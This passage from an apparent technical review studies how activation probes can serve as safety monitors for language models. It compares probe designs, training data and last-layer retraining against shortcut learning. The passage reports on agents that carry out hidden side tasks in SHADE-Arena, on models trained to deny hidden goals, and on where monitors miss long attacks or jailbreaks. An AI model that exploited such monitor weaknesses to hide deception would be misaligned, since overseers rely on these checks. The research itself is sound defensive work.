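The last increase comes mainly from the false alarm rate on long benign prompts, which rose from 7.8% to 82.1%. Results for designs that use the highest token score varied widely between random starting points, so these figures don't prove that more heads are harmful.

An automated search also had mixed results. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. The final design had an overall error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the windowed probe's. However, it missed 11.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary attention probe. The search had not scored candidates on jailbreaks, so it did not favour designs that handled them well.

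The hard negatives come closest to a test for shortcuts, because they are harmless requests that use the vocabulary of an attack. On short hard negatives, the false alarm rate was 11.4% for the linear probe, 10.1% for the attention probe and 6.7% for the windowed probe. The probes differed much more on long prompts and jailbreaks. All of them had seen other hard negatives in training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger probe could have handled these requests without having seen such examples. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

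### Adding capacity only for doubtful cases

A monitor can also pass difficult inputs to a much larger classifier. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. One version of the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

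Oldfield and colleagues (2025) propose a probe called a truncated polynomial classifier, which starts with a linear score and can add terms that multiply activations together. An operator can compute these extra terms only when the linear score is unclear.

These arrangements help with a shortcut only if the shortcut leaves the first stage uncertain. The difference-of-means probe in the earlier example was nearly as confident about benign commands as about harmful ones. A system that rechecks only scores near the threshold would rarely send such a mistake to the second stage, however good that stage was.

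### Lie detection on balanced data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for larger probes. They trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts that they believe is the largest and most diverse of its kind. They labelled each transcript by whether the assistant's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. To label so many transcripts, they mostly used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

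They also removed several obvious shortcuts before training. About three quarters of the transcripts consist of a question, a true or false answer, and a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on the assistant's reply to the follow-up:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
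| False | No | Honest |

With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself. This is the exclusive-or pattern from the last section. A linear probe can succeed here only if the language model has already computed whether the reply is false, or something close to it.

The transcripts come from 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Every family's training data contain equal numbers of lies and honest replies, so recognising the family doesn't help a probe, whereas recognising the dataset could help in Fomin's collection. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. In families where a model had written its own replies, they added replies it had not written, so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

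#### The four probes

All four probes use the same six layers of the language model, but they differ in how much of the text they read:

- The **linear** probe reads one token near the end of the transcript. It has a separate linear classifier for each layer and averages their scores.
- The **MLP** probe reads the same token and layers but uses an MLP with 256 hidden units for each layer.
- The **covariance** probe reads all the tokens in the last user and assistant turns. It compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers, then uses their averages and how they vary together across the text.
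- The **axial** probe reads the same turns with a small transformer, which alternates between attention across tokens and attention across layers.

Replacing a linear probe with an MLP changes only capacity, while replacing the MLP with either of the other two widens the span and changes the design.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task. They used 14 scenarios, with 700 runs for each of nine language models. After every step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations once with "No." as the reply and once with "Yes." They used the difference between the two scores, which cancels anything that the transcript adds equally to both, such as an effect of its topic or length.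 This scoring method therefore offers some protection against shortcuts whichever probe is used.

#### A large advantage on one model

On most of the larger language models, the AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception:

| Probe | Parameters on Kimi K3 | AUROC on held-out FIBS data | AUROC on SHADE-Arena | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
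| Linear | 43,014 | 0.923 | 0.89 | 16.4% |
| MLP | 11.0 million | 0.917 | 0.94 | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 0.999 | 0.98 | 64.5% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.999 | 0.98 | 61.2% |

The FIBS figures come from tuning runs. The linear and MLP probe figures are averages over single layers, which may understate how well the layers perform together.

The number of parameters can't explain these results, because the MLP probe has the most and the covariance probe has half as many. How much of the text a probe reads probably matters more. On BashArena, a second test with system-administration tasks, the gap on Kimi K3 was even wider. The covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 with all three follow-up questions tried, while the linear and MLP probes ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

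It isn't clear why Kimi K3 differs. Its transcripts include the agent's earlier reasoning, which the other models' transcripts leave out by default. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues restored that reasoning for another model family, Nemotron-3, the wide-span probes did not outperform the others. Tuning may have limited the MLP's performance. They chose all probes' training settings using a different model, and the best settings for Kimi K3 would have raised the MLP's AUROC on held-out FIBS data from 0.917 to 0.946.

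Replacing the linear probe with an MLP still raised the score on SHADE-Arena from 0.89 to 0.94, an exception to the pattern in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Fomin. This fits the last section's argument that a larger probe has little to correct if a linear probe already fits the training data, because linear probes did not fit FIBS perfectly. On Qwen3.5-397B, the average AUROC for single layers on held-out FIBS data was 0.925 with linear probes and 0.956 with MLPs, and the wide-span probes reached at least 0.997. A richer probe could therefore learn something more, and the balanced data made it less likely that this would be a shortcut.

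Better results on held-out FIBS data didn't always carry over to the agents. With thresholds set to give a 1% false-positive rate on the test's own honest steps, a wide-span probe had the highest recall of the four probes on seven of the nine models. On the largest Nemotron-3 model, though, the linear probe caught 45.6% of the steps after an agent had begun its side task, the MLP caught 39.2%, and the wide-span probes caught 30% or less. On the smallest Nemotron-3 model, the MLP caught 23.2%, the linear probe 18.7%, the axial probe 9.0% and the covariance probe 3.2%. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, where the activations may contain less usable information about deception.

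#### Lies that the text does not reveal

Two further tests compare the four probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one, a hint pushes a model away from the answer it consistently gives without the hint. The wide-span probes did better than the linear and MLP probes throughout. The other test uses politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so there was little room for added capacity and span to improve the results.

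Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the axial probe on models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models deny having the same goal, but only one is lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and it can't have relied on suspicious wording because the transcripts have the same structure. Over eight such models, however, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. A method with no trained probe, which measures how strongly the model prefers the admitting reply to the denying one, did about as well, with a median of 0.913. These results show that the information needed to detect the lie is available in the model, but not that a probe needs to be large to find it.

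#### More data and more families

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data by training each probe on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts for three language models. Going from about 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena in all 12 combinations of probe and model, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Ten of the gains were 0.01 or smaller. By far the largest was 0.175, for the MLP on Kimi K3, where the linear probe gained only 0.007. A researcher with only a quarter of the data could easily have concluded that added capacity was harmful on that model.

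The number of families mattered less. On Qwen3.5-397B, drawing a fixed number of transcripts from more or fewer families changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 transcripts and at most 0.005 with 39,000. The clearest gains came at 6,000 transcripts, where using several families instead of one raised the mean AUROC by up to 0.049.

This need not conflict with Kramár and colleagues' emphasis on diverse data, because the two experiments vary different things. Most FIBS families share the same follow-up design, so even one may be enough to break the link between "yes" and lying. Kramár and colleagues' short prompts, however, contained no attacks buried in hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, and another source of short prompts would not have supplied any.

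#### What FIBS leaves open about shortcuts

The follow-up design fills the training data with conflict cases for two possible shortcuts, the wording of the reply and the truth of the first answer. But Hollinsworth and colleagues did not plant a known shortcut in training and then reverse it in the test. Their results therefore support using larger probes on data without the obvious shortcuts, and they don't show whether a larger probe would resist a shortcut that remained. One could find out by training the same four probes on a version of FIBS in which lies are longer than honest replies, then testing them on short lies and long honest replies.

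### The comparisons side by side

In the table, an arrow goes from the smaller or original probe to the changed one. For Gemini, familiar data means short attacks, the test set most like its training data. A dash means there is no matching comparison.

| Study | What changed | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Capacity: SVM → MLP | Accuracy 99.0% for both | About 23–30% on harmless word swaps for both; 82.7% → 90.2% after rewording |
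| Fomin | Capacity: logistic regression → MLP | — | Accuracy 81.8% → 80.1%; pooled AUROC 0.912 → 0.841 |
| *Probing for Knowledge Attribution* | Capacity: linear → MLP | — | MLP at chance, linear probe above it |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Mainly span: last token → all tokens | — | Consistently poor → mean AUROC above 0.91 for the best probes |
| Kramár and colleagues | Combination of tokens: average → highest moving average | Missed attacks 13.7% → 11.4% | Missed long attacks 99.1% → 1.7%; false alarms on long prompts 0.5% → 13.6% |
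| Kramár and colleagues | Capacity and combination of tokens: linear → attention | Missed attacks 13.7% → 10.0% | Missed jailbreaks 70.5% → 2.4%; missed long attacks 99.1% → 87.9% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Training data: long prompts added for the attention probe | Missed attacks 10.0% → 9.4% | Missed long attacks 87.9% → 1.3% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Kimi K3 | Capacity: linear → MLP | AUROC 0.923 → 0.917 | SHADE-Arena AUROC 0.89 → 0.94 |
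| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Kimi K3 | Span and design: MLP → covariance | AUROC 0.917 → 0.999 | SHADE-Arena AUROC 0.94 → 0.98 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, three models | Training data: about 39,000 → 152,980 transcripts | — | SHADE-Arena AUROC up by 0.0005 to 0.175 |

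## What does retraining only the last layer show?

The probes in the last section differed in size, span and training data, often all at once. Last-layer retraining is a cleaner experiment because it keeps a network's features fixed and changes only the weights applied to them. If accuracy on the conflict cases recovers, the features were good enough and the original weights caused the errors. A linear probe is also a linear layer on frozen features, so these results are some of the closest evidence on what limits probes.

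### How deep feature reweighting works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run held-out examples through the network and save its features, the numbers that used to enter the last layer.
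3. Build a balanced set by keeping every held-out example from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a regularised logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, with features $z_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the fourth step minimises

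$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 pictures, while the network produces 2,048 features. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA, averaging three fits instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 88.6%.

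DFR raised worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages, which weight each group by its share of the training data, fell because the shortcut helps on the common groups. DFR did about as well as the best loss-changing method, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

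Retraining more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% after retraining the last layer, 87.2% after the last two layers, 83.0% after the last block of layers and 77.8% after the whole network. The balanced set had only a few hundred pictures, far too few to train a deep network from scratch, so a larger set might give a different order. Still, if the last layer had been too simple for the task, retraining two layers should have done better than retraining one.

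### What the network had already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues tested more directly whether the networks had learned to recognise the birds. They trained a network on Waterbirds with every conflict case removed, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds did barely better, at 95.5%.

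The network's score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This sum has the same form as $\alpha h + \beta c$ in the harmful-request example, with the bird in place of harmfulness and the background in place of the command form. The network could recognise the bird, but its last layer gave the background too much weight ($\beta$) compared with the bird ($\alpha$).

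Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy even in networks first trained without any examples of the rare groups. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues removed all blond men from the first stage of training, which left a worst-group accuracy of 21.7%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 89.0%. On CivilComments, the same procedure raised it from 8.4% to 66.5%.

The balanced data should be new to the network, though. When the retraining set reused the network's training examples, DFR reached only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, probably because the network had memorised the rare examples and their features were therefore easier to classify than those of new examples.

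These results also qualify Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can completely ignore a complex feature. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit above a second picture and made the digit agree with the label in every training example. The network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear layer fitted to its features on balanced data still classified the second picture well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

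A control experiment makes it less clear where this information came from. Features from a network trained only on the upper digits were enough to classify the second picture with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs. Training on the stacked pictures raised accuracy to 99% for digits but made little difference for clothing or photographs. So a linear layer can sometimes read a feature that training never rewarded, because general-purpose features happen to carry it, which helps probes because they depend on reading such features.

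### Shortcuts that survive retraining

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but no malignant case did. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant pictures in the held-out and test sets.

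| Group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR caught many more cancers, but false alarms on benign lesions without a patch rose from 5.7% to 22.3%. Much of this change looks like a shift in the threshold. Only 12% of the training pictures were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so the new layer would classify more lesions as malignant even if it ranked them no better. The original network also did no worse on malignant pictures with a pasted patch than on those without one, which suggests the patches didn't mislead it much.

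The new layer may have reached 98.6% by learning to recognise the pasting, because every malignant picture with a patch had a pasted one in both retraining and testing. A developer who writes artificial conflict cases for a monitor could introduce a new shortcut in the same way.

Le and colleagues suggest that the features are responsible. Some responded only to lesions and some only to patches, but others responded to both, and DFR kept some of these mixed features. The last layer can sometimes correct for a mixed feature. For example, if one feature measures $h + c$ and another measures $c$, weights of 1 and −1 leave only $h$. But one of the mixed features responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. Subtracting another feature can't restore the lesion information it lost. This evidence comes from activation maps of a few selected features,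 and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

Information can also disappear before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) used balanced data to select useful features from all layers, then fitted a linear layer to them. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with DFR on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on another skin-lesion dataset (69.7% versus 67.3%), though the skin-lesion results varied a lot between runs. It was lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so these networks had lost little useful information by the last layer.

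### Why did unbalanced data seem to help?

Balanced data remove the shortcut's advantage, which seems to explain DFR's success. But earlier work had found that refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tried to explain why, and their first explanation failed.

They suspected neural collapse, in which a network trained for long enough maps all the training examples of a class to nearly the same features. Common groups would dominate those features and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so refitting on them could give a boundary with a large margin for every group. To check, they measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between them:

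$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\, \Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, the two $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring this measure to zero. It stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data differed by less than a factor of ten.

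The part about margins also failed. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was still far from the largest-margin boundary, which is consistent with the slow convergence that Soudry and colleagues proved. The smallest margin in a group also poorly predicted accuracy on that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary network on the held-out examples. Refitting the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. A refitted layer did about as well as an ordinary network trained at the same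 ratio as the held-out data.

Refitting the last layer without any rebalancing gave no clear improvement on any of the four standard benchmarks. The gains reported in earlier work had other causes. On Waterbirds, that work used validation data that were better balanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, it started from networks weakened by a poor class-balancing method, which left more room for improvement.

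The difference-of-means probe shows why balance can matter this much. Suppose again that the command form shifts the activations by $a$ and harmfulness shifts them by $b$, at right angles. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $p$ of each class, the probe's direction is

$$w = (2p - 1)\,a + b$$

and the average score of a benign command is

$$\frac{(2p-1)|a|^2 - |b|^2}{2}$$

With shifts of 3 and 1, this score is 4 when $p = 1$ and 3.55 when $p = 0.95$. Refitting on any amount of fresh data with the same $p$ gives the same score. The score drops below zero only when $p$ is under about 0.56, and the shortcut disappears from $w$ at $p = 0.5$. Overcoming a strong shortcut may therefore require almost perfectly balanced data.

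On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. The balancing method also mattered on CelebA, where Hill and colleagues got better results by discarding examples from the larger groups than by giving the smaller groups more weight. This fits the earlier point that reweighting can make no difference when a classifier can fit every example, whereas discarding examples changes what it has to fit.

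### Balancing without group labels

Balancing the classes already balances the groups a little. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training pictures in CelebA, but if blond and non-blond pictures are given equal total weight, blond men's share of the total weight rises to 2.9%.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) goes further by using the first classifier's mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20%. In the second stage, example $i$ has the weight

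$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls how much mistakes count. A penalty also keeps the new layer close to the old one.

These weights balance the groups implicitly because a classifier that relies on the shortcut gives conflict cases a low $\hat p_i$. Suppose $\hat p_i$ is 0.95 for ordinary examples and 0.25 for conflict cases. With $\gamma = 4.4$, each conflict case has about 22 times the weight of an ordinary example. If the classes are equal and 5% of the examples are conflict cases, they get 53% of the total weight. On Waterbirds, the same $\gamma$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight.

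AFR came close to DFR on three benchmarks, with worst-group accuracies of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It reached only 82.0% on CelebA, where the second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst and receives most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first classifier's predictions and the class labels, but the network couldn't balance the groups either.

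Another experiment tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from two sources, with the source as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0% with AFR and to 59.8% with DFR. A linear layer on these features therefore remained unreliable even when retrained with group labels.

AFR can do little if the held-out data contain no conflict cases, because it then has none to upweight. It also upweights mislabelled examples, because it can't distinguish them from conflict cases. If 1% of labels are wrong and the first classifier gives each wrong label a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for each correct label, the mislabelled examples receive about a third of the total weight at $\gamma = 4.4$.

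Another approach is to discover the shortcuts automatically and use them to define the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for two text classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their system rediscovered known shortcuts, including negation words. Applying DFR with the resulting groups raised accuracy on a test of misleading sentence pairs by up to 12.58 percentage points.

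Whitening doesn't need groups at all. It rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual penalty on a linear probe's squared weights equals

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the probe's weight after rescaling to equal variance. Directions with high variance are therefore cheap to use, and whitening removes the discount. It raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary linear probes by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA, but not significantly on MultiNLI. Combined with DFR or AFR, it helped only on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues suggest that on the other benchmarks, these methods had already moved the weights away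 from high-variance directions. Whitening assumes that shortcuts are the features that vary most, so it may not help against one that varies little.

### From a last layer to a probe

For a monitor, DFR means training a linear probe on group-balanced data. If Hill and colleagues' explanation carries over, refitting a monitor on more data with the same imbalance will help little, but improving the balance could help a lot.

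The nearest direct test is an experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) on short professional biographies. The researchers trained a linear classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then tested it on equal numbers of all four groups and compared it with a classifier trained on balanced data:

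| Training data | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors and female nurses | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| All four groups equally | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The model's activations evidently contained the information a linear classifier needed to identify a profession, but the unbalanced data had led the classifier to use gender instead. The result may not extend to safety monitors. A profession is usually easy to recognise from a biography, and the researchers knew what the shortcut was because they had created it.

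Tests of lie detectors also suggest that training data affects probe performance. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the eight earlier probes in their comparison, all linear, differed mainly in their training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions used to create honest and dishonest examples explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. These tests are less controlled because neither changed only the balance between known groups.

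DFR may also help less on a monitor, because a language model has usually had no training on the probe's labels. Most of the networks in the benchmarks had trained on the task's own labels, which helps create useful features. The closest comparison in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments is an image network trained only on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. DFR on its features reached 88.7% on Waterbirds, not far below the 92.9% with further training, but only 73.1% on CelebA, compared with 88.3%. ImageNet has many classes of birds and none for hair colour, which may explain the difference. It isn't obvious whether a given language model has learned features for lying that are as useful as the image network's features for birds.

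The intended feature may also be weak or overlap with the shortcut. If $a$ and $b$ are not perpendicular, a difference-of-means probe still responds to command form even with perfectly balanced data, because its direction $b$ points partly along $a$. Logistic regression can instead learn a direction perpendicular to $a$, but if the overlap is large, little of the harmfulness signal remains in that direction, and the probe needs more examples to separate it from noise.

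Deception may also involve several directions, in which case balancing the data for one kind of lie would do little for another. A small set of directions is sometimes enough. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe that used 8 to 15 well-chosen components nearly matched one trained on the target data. The L1 penalty may also suit language models less well than image networks, because it favours solutions that use few individual activation values, while a meaningful direction in a language model can be spread across thousands of them.

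### What to measure first

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether DFR is likely to help:

| Measurement | DFR is promising if | DFR is unlikely to be enough if |
|---|---|---|
| The current probe's scores in each group | Conflict cases do much worse than other examples | All groups do badly |
| Worst-group accuracy of a linear probe trained and tested on separate balanced sets | It is high | It is low, even with more examples |
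| The same test with the balanced set cut to half and a quarter | Accuracy has levelled off | Accuracy is still rising steeply and more conflict cases are hard to get |
| The balanced probe's AUROC on a new source | It stays high | It falls, which suggests another shortcut or a different concept |

The first two measurements require group labels for only a modest sample, but they also require a guess about what the shortcut is. Balancing commands and questions does not remove a difference in length, and balancing every combination of possible shortcuts soon becomes impractical. Five two-valued shortcuts and a two-valued label make 64 groups, and the size of the smallest group limits how many examples each can contribute.

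The developer must also measure false alarms again on ordinary traffic. A balanced set contains a much higher proportion of harmful requests and conflict cases than ordinary traffic, so a threshold chosen on it will usually be wrong in use. The developer can set each probe's threshold to give 1% false positives on real benign requests, then compare the old and new probes' recall in each group. If the gain disappears at those thresholds, the retraining mainly moved the boundary and did little to improve how the probe ranks requests.

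## Which changes to the training data help?

If the training data contain no conflict cases to balance, the developer has to find or write some. Advice to "use more data" doesn't settle which examples to add, because it can mean four different things:

- more examples from the sources already in use
- counterexamples to a known shortcut, such as benign commands
- new kinds of example, from other sources or situations
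- text that the monitored model itself produced (on-policy data), instead of text by people or other models (off-policy data)

### How many counterexamples does a probe need?

Suppose a share $e$ of each class breaks the pattern, with harmful requests phrased as questions and benign ones as commands. If the shifts $a$ for command form and $b$ for harmfulness again have lengths 3 and 1, then by the formula in the last section, a difference-of-means probe relies more on harmfulness than on command form only when $e$ exceeds 4/9. About 445 of every 1,000 training examples would have to be counterexamples.

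A probe that takes noise into account can manage with far fewer. Once some benign requests are commands, command form varies within the benign class, and the noise-weighted probe discounts directions that vary within a class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions, the counterexamples raise the variance along the shortcut from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + e(1-e)|a|^2$. A benign command then scores on average

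$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(1-2e)|a|^2}{\sigma^2 + e(1-e)|a|^2} - \frac{|b|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The share of counterexamples needed to make this negative depends on how cleanly the activations represent harmfulness:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| Very large | 44% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% |

A strong penalty on the weights undoes much of this advantage. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.99$ raises the required share from 0.9% back to 33%, because it adds to the variance in both directions.

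The 2026 experiment on feature strength also added counterexamples, labelled according to the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training set. This contradicts the difference-of-means formula, in which only the share counts, but it makes sense for logistic regression, because examples that the probe already classifies confidently have almost no influence on its weights. Adding more of them therefore hardly dilutes the counterexamples. This explanation is tentative, since the probes in that experiment had a strong regularization penalty and should have behaved much like difference of means. If the result holds for monitors, 50 counterexamples would have about the same effect in a training set of 10,000 as in one of 1,000.

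### Adding only one of the missing groups

Developers often add harmless requests that look like attacks, because false alarms are easy to notice and such requests are easy to write. In the example, that means adding benign commands but no harmful questions. A probe can then no longer fit the data by flagging every command, but it can still fit all three groups by flagging only harmful commands. It would then miss every harmful question.

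The feature-strength experiment tested this situation on all 663 pairs of features. Classifiers were trained on three of the four groups, with the third labelled by the intended feature, and tested on the fourth. Adding the third group moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 points of log-odds towards the intended feature, and the classifiers got the fourth group right in 69% of cases. They consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 points stronger than the intended feature. Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. Adding a third group also barely helped against shortcuts that affect the whole text, such as leetspeak.

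A difference-of-means probe has the same problem. Suppose the three groups are equally large, the shortcut feature shifts activations by 3 and the intended feature by 1, and the threshold is midway between the class averages. Harmful questions then score −2.9 on average, so the monitor misses them. Benign commands score 0.6 and trigger the monitor even though they are in the training data. A developer who suspects a shortcut therefore needs both kinds of conflict case, especially if the intended feature is weak.

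### More of the same

New examples from the same sources contain the same share of counterexamples, so they only let a probe estimate the same direction more precisely. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how far that precision goes. They trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels, and fitted a curve to the probe error, defined as one minus AUROC. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ labels, the error is roughly

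$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $E(N)$ is an error floor that depends on the model, and $B$ is a constant fitted for each task and model family. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 models, $B$ is 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Increasing the number of labels to a million lowers the error by less than another 0.005.

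Larger models had lower error floors. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. But the test examples were constructed the same way as the training examples, so the floors may differ on other kinds of data.

### More kinds of example

Adding new kinds of examples can change how a shortcut relates to the label. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three monitoring targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B using 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models. Each target had four to six test sets, 14 in all, and each set covered one kind of conversation. For instruction-following, one set contrasted answers with unjustified refusals,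 and another contrasted answers to the latest question with repeated answers to an earlier one.

Checkervarty fitted a learning curve to each set of results and read off the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. These are the medians for generated examples:

| Target | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Gain kept without own kind | AUROC on other kinds |
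|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction-following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

For every target, a probe learns any one kind of conversation from about ten examples, but the targets differ in how much examples of other kinds help. For high-stakes situations, almost any kind can replace any other. For instruction-following, most of a mixed training set helps little on a given test, so the developer needs examples of every kind. With real examples, the targets ranked in the same order, with AUROCs of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59 on other kinds of conversation.

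The last column suggests a way to plan a dataset before any real traffic is available. If there are $K$ kinds and a probe trained on one has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed set must be larger than a set of one kind by a factor of

$$1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

This equals 1 when the kinds are interchangeable and $K$ when transfer is no better than guessing. With six kinds and $T = 0.59$, it gives 5.1, close to the measured median of 4.7 for real instruction-following data. For synthetic examples, it was often wrong by a factor of two or more on individual test sets.

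Poor transfer could mean that the kinds are different concepts, or that each kind has its own shortcut. Shortcuts seem to explain some of the instruction-following results. A probe trained on real examples of refusals was near chance on every other kind. Those refusals came from templates, so the probe could succeed by recognising their wording without learning anything about whether a reply did what the user asked.

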